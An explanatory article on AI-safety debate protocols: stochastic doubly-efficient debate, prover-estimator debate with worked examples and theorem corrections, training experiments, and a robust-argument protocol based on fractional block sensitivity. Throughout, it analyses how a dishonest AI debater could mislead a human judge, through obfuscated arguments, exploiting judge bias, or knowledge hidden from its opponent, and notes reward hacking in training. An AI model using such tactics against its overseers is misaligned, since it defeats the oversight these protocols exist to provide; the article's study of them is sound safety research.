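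Any plan of T steps satisfies the condition with K of about T, but the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. For a plan with a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000.

The protocol uses the condition to set its tolerance, allowing errors of up to about 1/(150K) in each probability. If all of Alice's probabilities are within this tolerance, her record is what an honest debater would produce with a slightly different population of raters. The condition then guarantees that the probability of a yes changes by less than 1/150. If an error is clearly larger, Bob will very probably notice, because he estimates every probability himself from many predicted answers.

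With these settings, the judge accepts a correct "yes" answer at least 60% of the time and a wrong one at most 40%. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result raises the honest side's chance of winning to about 99%.

The number of questions to people grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the plan, so for a fixed K it is constant, but it is very large. With K = 1, the protocol's formula has the judge ask the same question about 20 million times, because the judge has to detect differences of less than 0.2 percentage points. The bounds in the proof are loose, and a tighter analysis would probably require far fewer repetitions. Still, when human judgment is random, the claim that the protocol needs a constant amount of it describes only how the number of questions grows, not how many a debate would need.

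*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked version of the main proof, written in Lean. This version has somewhat different constants, and its random numbers come from outside the debate instead of from the debaters. The check is very good evidence that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't test whether people and language models satisfy them.

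### When Alice has to find the plan

In the examples so far, the researcher supplies the plan. Often the researcher would rather ask whether caffeine improves learning and have the AI system work out how to answer. Alice then proposes a plan and a step-by-step justification, which together form what complexity theorists call a witness. The debate is about a fixed set of instructions: check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then carry out the plan. If Alice's plan is bad, Bob can point to the step of the justification that a person would reject.

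The method also extends to the versions of NP and MA in which the algorithm that checks a solution can consult human judgment. These classes contain the problems whose solutions a very patient person could check by reading everything. The theorems assume that the honest debater already has a good solution, and they don't limit how long it takes to find one.

In the table of costs, T is the number of steps in the plan, S is the memory the plan uses, and *l* is the length of one question to a person. The times apply to Alice when her answer is right and to Bob when it is wrong.

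| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | always |
| Fixed answers, pointing | O(T log T) | O(*l* log T) | O(1) | always |
| Fixed answers, Alice supplies a solution | O(T) | O(*l* log T) | O(1) | always |
| Random answers | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) | O(K²) | at least 60% |
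| Random answers, Alice supplies a solution | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) | O(K²) | at least 60% |

The O(T) in the third row is probably a mistake. The protocol is the same as in the row above, and the paper's overview of results lists O(T log T) for both. The log T factor comes from tracking positions in the record, which takes about 20 bits for a million lines.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two systems with equal abilities, proper incentives to debate, and one of them telling the truth. Doubly-efficient debate makes the first assumption less of a problem, because the honest debater needs only enough time to run the plan, however strong the opponent is. The other assumptions remain. The theorems show that an efficient honest strategy exists and wins more often than it loses, but they don't show that training will find it.

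### The cost of writing everything out

An obfuscated argument needs steps that neither debater can settle, and this model has none. Every line in Alice's record is either a mechanical step or a prediction about human judgment, and the model assumes that both debaters can make those predictions accurately. Bob can find a false line by running the plan himself and comparing his results with hers.

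This relies heavily on Bob's ability to predict human judgments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that their model may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and they ask whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. They also leave open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly.

In doubly-efficient debate, real people check the disputed step, and a system loses the debate if it imitates them badly at that step or misreports what they would say. Barnes and Christiano instead considered using an imitation of a human judge for fully written arguments.

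The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole human-checkable argument. In the review with 1,000 quick judgments, she has to produce a million lines even though she needed only 1,000 steps to reach her answer, and Bob has to go through them. If the human-checkable version is much longer than that, neither debater can finish, and the guarantee is useless however few questions the judge has to ask. The protocol also can't handle the exponentially long arguments that debaters with unlimited computing power can use to settle any problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore ask whether some protocol between these extremes could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring a human-checkable argument of polynomial length. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt at such a protocol.

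## Prover-estimator debate

In a recursive debate, Bob wins by choosing the subclaim that contains Alice's mistake, and obfuscated arguments defeat him because he can't find it. In prover-estimator debate, he doesn't have to find it. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the mistake is, the difficulty now falls on Alice, who has to find an error in Bob's estimates.

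Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in a June 2025 preprint whose main theorem was wrong. Three other researchers found the error, restated the theorem with a different definition of stability, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version, dated 23 July 2026, replaces the preprint's definitions and theorems.

### The rules

The debaters argue about a yes-or-no question. The rules fix in advance the number of rounds, d, and a number ρ that limits how fragile Alice's argument may be.

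1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The judge draws yes or no at random, using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she gets a small opening reward.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
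5. The judge draws a truth value for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains or loses depending on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability Bob gave it, and the debaters return to step 3.
7. After d rounds, a human judges the last claim. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the human's answer takes the place of the draw.

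Suppose Bob gave a claim 30% and Alice says this is too low. She wins 0.7 times the round's stake from Bob if the draw makes the claim true, and loses 0.3 times the stake to him if the draw makes it false. These gains and losses cancel on average when Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 30%, so Alice profits on average only if they imply more than 30%.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, they are:

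| Stage | What the judge compares with Bob's estimate | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Alice's answer | 1/256 |
| Round 1 | his estimates for the first set of subclaims | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | his estimates for the second set | 1/16 |
| Round 3 | his estimates for the third set | 1/4 |
| Last claim | the human's answer | 1 |

### A bug that nobody can find

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are.

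Suppose such a function has 1,000 lines, exactly one of which is faulty. Both debaters know this because the program fails a test, but neither can find the line. Alice claims that the function has no bug. She divides it into ten blocks of 100 lines and claims that each block is fine.

Bob says the function has a 0% chance of being bug-free, so Alice gets no opening reward. He then gives each of the ten blocks a 90% chance of being fine and adds that exactly one of them is faulty. Every draw from these estimates contains one faulty block, which agrees with his 0%, so Alice gains nothing. If Bob had treated the blocks as independent, his estimates would have implied a 35% chance that all ten were fine, and Alice could have earned a reward by saying that 0% was too low.

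Alice now picks a block. In nine cases out of ten it is fine, so Bob's 90% estimate is off by ten percentage points, or 1/q. She divides the block into ten pieces. Bob gives each piece a 99% chance of being fine, since the bug has a 10% chance of being in this block and could be in any of the ten pieces. He is now usually off by one point, or 1/q². In the third round he is usually off by a tenth of a point.

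Finally, a human looks at one line, which Bob rates 99.9% likely to be correct. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, which averages to zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap and still cancel. Her false answer therefore earns her nothing on average, even though Bob never found the bug.

### When Bob lies

Now suppose Alice is right and can answer all of her own subclaims correctly, but Bob gives her claim a probability of 0%. She loses the opening reward of 1/256. She says his estimate is too low, then breaks her claim into subclaims.

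What happens next depends on the stability of her argument. An argument has stability ρ if an error of a given size in Bob's probability for each subclaim can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times as much. With ρ = 4, Bob can support a completely wrong conclusion only if he is off by at least 25 points on some subclaim. Alice knows the answers, so she picks that one. To defend this error in the next round, he has to be off by at least 6.25 points on some subclaim of the subclaim. He can stop lying at any stage, but the price stays the same:

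| When the truth comes out | Bob's smallest possible error on the current claim | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 100 points | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | 25 points | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Round 3 | 6.25 points | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Human judgment | about 1.6 points | 1 | 1/64 |

If Bob had been honest from the start, Alice would have received the opening reward of 1/256 and nothing afterwards. By lying, he loses four times as much. The proof in the paper's appendix adds up Bob's gains and losses over all rounds. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving the size of his opening error multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1) − 1/ρ^d, which is negative. Bob therefore still loses if he opens with 50% for a true claim, but half as much as if he opens with 0%.

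The growing stakes work only if Alice's argument is stable enough. Suppose the 1,000-line function has no bug. Alice honestly says so and uses the same ten blocks, while Bob lies, using the same probabilities as before. His errors shrink from 10 percentage points to one, then to a tenth, because he can spread his false doubt over so many places. He waits for the human judgment and loses only 1/1,000, about a quarter of the 1/256 he would have lost by being honest. He therefore does better by denying a true claim.

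In that argument a single faulty block overturns the conclusion, so its stability is 10. With ρ = 10 the theorem does guarantee Alice a payoff, but only 1/10,000. An overseer could do as well by checking lines at random, since a random check finds a single faulty line one time in 1,000.

### The error in the preprint

The preprint measured Bob's errors using conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given the truth values of the earlier ones. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true without conditioning on the others.

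Suppose Alice's conclusion holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and all three are. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, regardless of whether the others are true. His estimates imply a 2.8% chance that the conclusion is false, so a 10-point error on each subclaim becomes an error of less than three points on the conclusion. The preprint's theorem assumed that errors always shrink in this way, by at least half.

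But Bob can instead say that there is a 90% chance that all three subclaims are true and a 10% chance that all three are false. Each subclaim on its own is still off by only 10 points, and the conclusion is now also off by 10. He can do even better by saying that there is a 15% chance that exactly two are false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim is in two of the three pairs, so it is still false only 10% of the time, but the conclusion fails 15% of the time.

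The preprint's definition left out both of these answers. Once the first subclaim turns out to be false, Bob's conditional probability for the second is off by far more than 10 points, so the definition treated his errors as large. With marginal probabilities, his errors are small and the argument has a stability of 1.5. If false subclaims could overturn the conclusion, ρ can never be less than 1, because Bob can always say that they are false together. The preprint's requirement of one half therefore cannot be met under the corrected definition, and an honest Alice must accept that Bob's errors may grow on the way to the conclusion. The corrected ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

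### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

In the bug example, Bob divided his doubt evenly. This isn't enough in general, because Alice may know something about where mistakes tend to be. The proof requires Bob to have a good reply to every strategy she could use.

Bob's probabilities only have to be indistinguishable from the truth to Alice, not accurate for each subclaim. On average over the training questions, no test she can carry out should give noticeably different results for the real truth values than for truth values drawn from his probabilities. The idea comes from work on forecasting. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. If nobody can pick out the wet days in advance, the forecasts pass the test, even though none of them showed whether it would rain that day.

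Suppose Alice makes 1,000 claims about parts of programs and 900 of them are correct. If Bob gives every claim a 50% probability, Alice can make money by betting that his estimates are too low, so he learns to say 90%. She then notices that only 60% of the claims about time zones are correct and bets that his estimates for those are too high, so he lowers them. Eventually she has no bet left that wins on average, though Bob may still be unable to tell whether any particular claim is true.

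The proof makes this precise with online gradient descent, a standard method that corrects a guess a little each time someone finds an error in it:

1. Fix Alice's strategy, and let Bob start with the same probability for every pattern of truth values. With three subclaims there are eight patterns, each at 12.5%.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that tells the true patterns from Bob's with an average advantage of at least δ.
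3. If there is one, shift Bob's probabilities in the direction that reduces this advantage, and adjust them so that they add up to 100% again.
4. Repeat until no such test exists.

A known result about online gradient descent limits the number of corrections. The average advantage over T corrections shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Since every test found had an advantage of at least δ, the process must stop after a number of corrections proportional to 2^q/δ². With q = 3 subclaims and δ = 0.1, that is on the order of 800 corrections. To estimate a new claim, Bob replays the corrections, asking at each one what Alice would do. He therefore needs more computation than Alice, but it consists mostly of calls to Alice.

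Alice's reward in each round is a test of this kind. If it averaged much above zero, it would distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, and he would already have corrected them. So after the opening she can expect at most a few multiples of δ in total. As a further precaution for the human judgment, Alice also has to supply the evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to Bob's estimate. Cross-examination uses saved copies for a similar reason.

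This construction proves that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could carry it out on a hard question, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which are unknown. Training would instead have to find such a Bob from the human judgments at the ends of many debates, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### The two theorems

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 in the corrected paper makes two assumptions about the questions. The first is provability, which means that some strategy available to Alice answers every subclaim in the decomposition correctly. The second is that the decomposition has stability ρ. If each assumption holds on all but a fraction γ of the questions, Alice has a strategy that earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of them, however powerful Bob is.

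Soundness makes neither assumption. For every strategy Alice might use and every margin η, there is a Bob who keeps her expected payoff below

P(Alice is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

This Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question, and it can call Alice's strategy at every gate.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/256 (about 0.0039). If she answers only 70% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to 0.7/256 + η (about 0.0027 + η). Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice can't get around this limit by choosing a fragile argument full of questions that nobody can answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If stable arguments don't exist, a dishonest Alice still doesn't benefit, but an honest Alice may not benefit either.

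The main computational burden is Bob's size, which includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor comes from the 2^q patterns of truth values, since Bob has to assign a probability to each of them. It is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to be a small fixed number. The margin η also has to be well below Alice's payoff for the bound to be meaningful. If η is 1% of 1/256, the factor 1/η² is about 655 million.

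By these numbers, the protocol saves compute only for very large trees. A tree with ten subclaims per step and three steps has 1,000 leaves, and checking all of them would take far less compute than running a Bob of the size in the theorem. The tree grows as q^d, while 1/η² grows roughly as ρ^(2d), so the bound on Bob eventually falls below the size of the tree only if q is larger than ρ². With ρ = 4 this means at least 17 subclaims per step, and then 2^(3q) is already about 2 × 10¹⁵. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a trained Bob might need much less. But for debates that anyone could run, the evidence for the protocol has to come from experiments.

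The human effort required looks better, because each debate ends with a single human judgment. In an ordinary recursive debate where Bob can only guess where the flaw is, nothing shows that Alice was lying until he happens to reach it. Every prover-estimator debate produces some reward or penalty, though these are small early in the debate.

### Who moves first

Theorem 6.2 describes what happens when both debaters play well against each other. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, responds after seeing it. For example, a supermarket that prints its prices in a catalogue is a leader, and a rival that reads the catalogue before setting its own prices is a follower. At equilibrium, the supermarket has chosen the prices that are best for it given how the rival will respond.

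In the debate, Alice leads by fixing her strategy first, and Bob follows. This order suits an honest Alice because she gets her payoff whatever strategy Bob uses. Bob has to follow because the proof constructs his probabilities from Alice's strategy.

According to Theorem 6.2, if provability and stability hold on almost all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at every such equilibrium. With ε = 1%, she is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions. The equilibrium may be approximate, as long as each player's payoff is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best available.

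Suppose Alice is wrong on 20% of questions and the margin is 1%. Bob can then hold her payoff to 0.81/256, but she would get at least 0.98/256 by switching to the honest strategy, so answering 20% of questions wrongly can't be an equilibrium. However, she gains only about 0.0007 by switching, while a human judgment at the end of one debate can change her payoff by almost 1. With ε = 1%, the theorem also requires training to get both players within 0.00004 of their best payoff. That is demanding for reinforcement learning, which usually works with noisy rewards.

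The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Li and colleagues object that it doesn't ensure that honesty is the best policy on each question. The theorem limits how many questions Alice gets wrong, but not which ones. A system that gave false answers to one question in 50 could stay within the limit even if those questions were the most important. The preprint suggested that an average-case analysis was probably unavoidable, but the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 doesn't use one.

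Their other objection is that Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. This matters most in training, because every change in Alice may make Bob's probabilities wrong, and he has to adapt before she receives a useful reward. If he adapts too slowly, she can learn to exploit his old mistakes instead of learning to tell the truth.

### Training the two players

The paper's appendix first recommends that experiments give the debaters different roles. Alice should propose and defend a solution, while Bob should look for flaws and judge how plausible her evidence is. In most earlier experiments, the debaters differed only in who spoke first. Separate roles also suit open-ended tasks, where someone has to propose a solution before anyone can discuss it.

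The second recommendation is to obtain explicit probabilities. A researcher could ask a language model the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model assigns to the word "true". After Alice writes an argument, the researcher could ask both models whether each claim in turn seems true and compare their probabilities.

The third is to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has had time to adapt to her current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest watching Alice's average payoff. If it stays below the known threshold, training has failed to produce honest answers. A high payoff would be reassuring only if Bob's strategy is close to his best reply, because a dishonest Alice would also get a high payoff against a weak Bob.

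Even without this protocol, two players take longer to train than one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate in front of a language-model judge with training a single model against the same kind of judge. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to produce better solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak accuracy, but it stayed there, while the single model's accuracy declined with further training. The experiment also shows that an equilibrium is hard to recognise, because a steady win rate can mean either that neither player is changing or that both are changing in ways that offset each other.

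Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, starting with a one-billion-parameter model, and questions about long reading passages with known answers. Stronger commercial models judged the last claim in each debate by majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, following the advice to let Bob catch up.

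Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and his probabilities were often close to 50% even though he could read the passage. Alice's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and her behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better after 120 iterations, which took four days.

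Guan and Hou say that these results don't refute the theory, but they also call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. The experiment can't support the second claim, because they tested only small models with shallow debates, and their own list of limitations starts with model size and computing power. They also trained Bob directly on the checkers' verdicts about subclaims, with a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, instead of letting him learn from the debate's rewards. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscation. It does show that a debate needs a prover who can break down a claim sensibly, which provability assumes. Guan and Hou propose training Bob separately until his probabilities are reliable, restricting Alice's subclaims to a few fixed types, and only then training the two together.

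### The argument over the 2025 paper

Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was really impressed by the technical work, but that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and expected it to change in the next version.

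Her main reason was that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring suspicious arguments. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. The ten-block argument shows what she meant. When the function has no bug, Alice has a correct argument and can answer every subclaim, but with ρ = 4 she loses most of her guaranteed payoff.

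Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch for debate, asked why this wasn't a significant advance. He argued that if people already knew that only completeness was at risk, a protocol with a completeness proof should impress them. He also wondered whether Barnes doubted that the small Bob in the soundness proof mattered in practice. Barnes replied that she didn't think the protocol handled her original cases. Irving agreed with her first comment. According to the post, the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

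Barnes was right about her own examples, and the 2026 correction strengthened her case because errors can no longer be expected to shrink as they move up the argument. But the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. It lets an honest Alice win with a stable argument even when the judge can't tell it from an obfuscated one, without requiring Bob to find a flaw.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because there are usually short, stable arguments for the things debaters know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example,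 they would have found any flaw in Bob's proof, but not in Alice's claims about factors. Such a protocol could accept a long and fragile argument if the debaters had a quick way to find its flaws.

Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that the stability requirement ruled out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. This was true of the preprint's definition. The corrected definition admits these arguments with a larger ρ, but then Alice's payoff shrinks until debate is no better than random checking. Another reader gave the example of whether the largest human is a man. If a random man is even slightly more likely to be larger than a random woman, the largest of several billion people is almost certainly a man, so a tiny change in that probability near 50% reverses the answer.

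A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example with the bug, she could then pick a block she knows is fine, say 90% is too low, and win every time. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same knowledge, and that Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything from a similar model that can see her reasoning. He conceded that this fails if she is a stronger or very different model. Bob would therefore have to know what Alice knows throughout training.

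Charlie Steiner asked about human bias. Suppose people tend to reject claims that sound negative, including the true claim that a certain drug doesn't help patients. If Bob honestly gives this claim a probability of 95%, Alice can steer the debate to it, and the human will judge it false. If Bob instead predicts the human's mistake and gives the claim 5%, that estimate is inconsistent with his estimates for the supporting evidence, and Alice can exploit the inconsistency. Irving didn't claim that the protocol solves this. He described debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation in which people judge every branch. If biased judges make that computation unsafe, the shortcut is unsafe too.

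The post also suggests a way to make arguments stable. Wherever the debate depends on one human judgment, Alice could offer many independent pieces of evidence and let the majority decide. If each of 99 pieces is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes what happens when the pieces of evidence share a source of error. If 99 studies all use the same faulty dataset, they may all be wrong together 1% of the time, so the majority is also wrong 1% of the time. Checking individual studies wouldn't reveal this, because each has the same error rate as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already warned in the preprint that questions to the human judge can't establish independence, which requires other knowledge of how the evidence was produced. A judge given three pieces of evidence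 for a claim would have to work out whether they are independent, and the two debaters may be the only ones who know.

Pfau thought the practical question was how often stable arguments exist, and he suggested a way to study it. The debaters read a proof in a textbook and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge sees only the question. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute. The honest debater has to explain why one proof is more natural for a textbook than another, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

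## Debate restricted to robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano noticed in 2020 that if an argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong, Bob can find an error by guessing. In October 2026, Li and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol that works for many ways of combining subclaims. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better.

### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule that determines whether a claim is true from the truth values of its subclaims. For example, the rule could count a claim as true if a majority of the published papers on it support it. The protocol also fixes the number of rounds, d, and a limit, ρ, on how sensitive Alice's argument may be to errors.

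1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She breaks the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. Under the agreed rule, these answers must imply the answer she is defending, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim, Alice has to defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
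5. After d rounds, a human judges the last claim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

Bob doesn't estimate how likely any subclaim is to be true, and he doesn't need to know which one is false.

The protocol depends heavily on the agreed rule, which must give the right answer whenever every subclaim is answered correctly. Suppose a field has 500 papers and Alice lists only the 99 that support her answer. Everything she says about those 99 may be true, but their majority vote is misleading. The rule has to reject such a list, so a person must be able to tell that it is incomplete. Li and colleagues also let the rule reject some correct breakdowns that are hard to check. Alice loses if she proposes one of these, so she has to look for a different breakdown.

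### A majority of 99 papers

In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and people would accept this if most of the sound published papers supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding an error. He can ignore the other 33 papers, because an error about any of those would support her conclusion.

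If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error can overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only one in 50. The sensitivity of her answers is one divided by the chance of finding an error that Bob can guarantee himself, so it is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case and 50 in the second. With ρ = 4, her first argument passes the check, but she loses immediately if she makes the second.

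The last column shows the average number of debates needed to catch a false answer after three such rounds, if Alice makes as few errors as possible.

| Papers that Alice says support her | Errors needed to overturn the result | Sensitivity | Bob's chance per round | Debates needed over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 770 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% | 162 |
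| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 58.5 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 8 |

A slightly larger majority makes a big difference. Going from 50 papers to 55 makes the argument more than 160 times cheaper to check.

### Fractional block sensitivity

For rules other than a majority vote, Bob needs a general measure of sensitivity. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, which comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, trace it to independent work by Tal and by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan.

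A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them changes the conclusion. When she says that 66 papers support her, any 17 of those form a sensitive block. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here it is 3, because three blocks of 17 use 51 papers and leave 15, too few for a fourth.

The fractional version allows blocks to overlap but gives each block B a weight w_B. For any subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is the largest possible total weight:

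fbs = max Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, which maximises a sum under limits on other sums. For the 66 papers, the best solution gives every set of 17 the same weight, and each paper reaches its limit of 1 when the total weight is 66/17.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why fractional block sensitivity (fbs) equals the stability of an argument in prover-estimator debate. A dishonest Bob assigns probabilities to different patterns of errors. Each pattern's probability corresponds to the weight of a block, and Bob's error on a subclaim is the total probability of the patterns that include it. If he can be off by at most one percentage point on each subclaim, he can shift the conclusion by at most fbs percentage points.

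Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same best value. In this case the dual gives a weight t_i to each subclaim:

fbs = min Σ t_i over all subclaims i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and the weights inside each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block includes at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the papers is again 66/17. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the sensitive blocks and the second as hitting them all.

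Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. In the majority vote, this gives each of the 66 papers the same chance, but other rules need unequal chances. Suppose a result holds if the data file is correct and at least two of three analyses agree with it, and Alice claims that the data file is correct and all three analyses agree. An error in the data file alone can overturn the result, but the analyses can overturn it only if two are wrong, so the data file gets a weight of 1 and each analysis gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore picks the data file 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he finds an error at least 40% of the time. If he picked each of the four with equal probability, he would find a faulty data file only 25% of the time.

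The calculation can be difficult because the dual has one condition for each sensitive block, and 99 subclaims can have up to about 2⁹⁹ blocks. A majority vote is easy because it treats all the papers alike. If the rule has no such structure, Bob can do the calculation only when Alice uses few subclaims.

Fractional block sensitivity also measures how many checks a verifier needs to test an untrusted claim. A verifier would have to confirm 50 papers to be certain of the majority. Kulkarni and Tal explain that if the verifier may miss a false claim half the time, the expected number of checks is the fractional block sensitivity, up to a constant factor. If 66 papers are claimed as supporters, checking three at random exposes a false majority at least 59% of the time. If only 50 are claimed, there may be a single error, and the verifier has to check 25 papers to find it half the time.

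Their paper also shows that the rule alone can't make an argument robust. Any rule that treats its q subclaims interchangeably, and whose result depends on the answers, has a sensitivity of at least √q for some set of answers. With 99 subclaims, that is about 10. Whether an argument is robust therefore depends on Alice's particular answers, so Bob has to check them in every round.

### How Bob catches a false answer

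Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and passes the checks in the current round. Some of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, since otherwise the rule would have given the true answer. Correcting all the wrong ones would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, while the total weight of all the subclaims is at most ρ, so Bob's random pick is one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

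If it is, Alice starts the next round defending another false answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the human judges the last claim and finds her answer false. This gives Theorem 4.2 in Li and colleagues' paper:

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ whenever her original answer is false.

The proof holds for any strategy Alice might use, including one that takes unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need to know the subject, only how the subclaims combine.

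Suppose a debate has three rounds and Alice says in each that 66 of 99 subclaims support her. Of the 99³ = 970,299 leaves in the full tree, 66³ = 287,496 count in her favour. If her conclusion is false, at least 17³ = 4,913 of those must be false, so Bob has at least a 1.7% chance of reaching a false one if he chooses among them at random.

An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer as soon as she loses once. After 174 debates, a false answer has at most a 5% chance of surviving. This requires 174 human judgments instead of one for each of the three-round tree's 970,299 leaves, and Alice has to answer 297 subclaims per debate. With ten rounds, the tree would have about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, and a false answer might lose as few as one in roughly 780,000 debates. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for the three-round tree, but the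 debaters would have to go through all its leaves.

These numbers assume that the human judge never makes a random mistake. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong, an honest Alice has an 83% chance of losing at least one of the 174 debates. The judge would then have to consider how often she loses. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.7%, and telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes around 700 debates.

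Consistent mistakes are worse, because a dishonest Bob can steer the debate towards them, as with the judge who thought 91 was prime. The rules could prevent this by having the judge make the random choice, which requires no expertise.

### Worst-case guarantees and dominant strategies

Li and colleagues' protocol and prover-estimator debate apply to the same class of problems. In both, Alice needs a robust argument whose subclaims she can answer correctly. Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. In their protocol, if Alice has a robust argument for the correct answer to a question, she wins every debate about it, whatever Bob does. If she gives a false answer, Bob catches her with the probability above.

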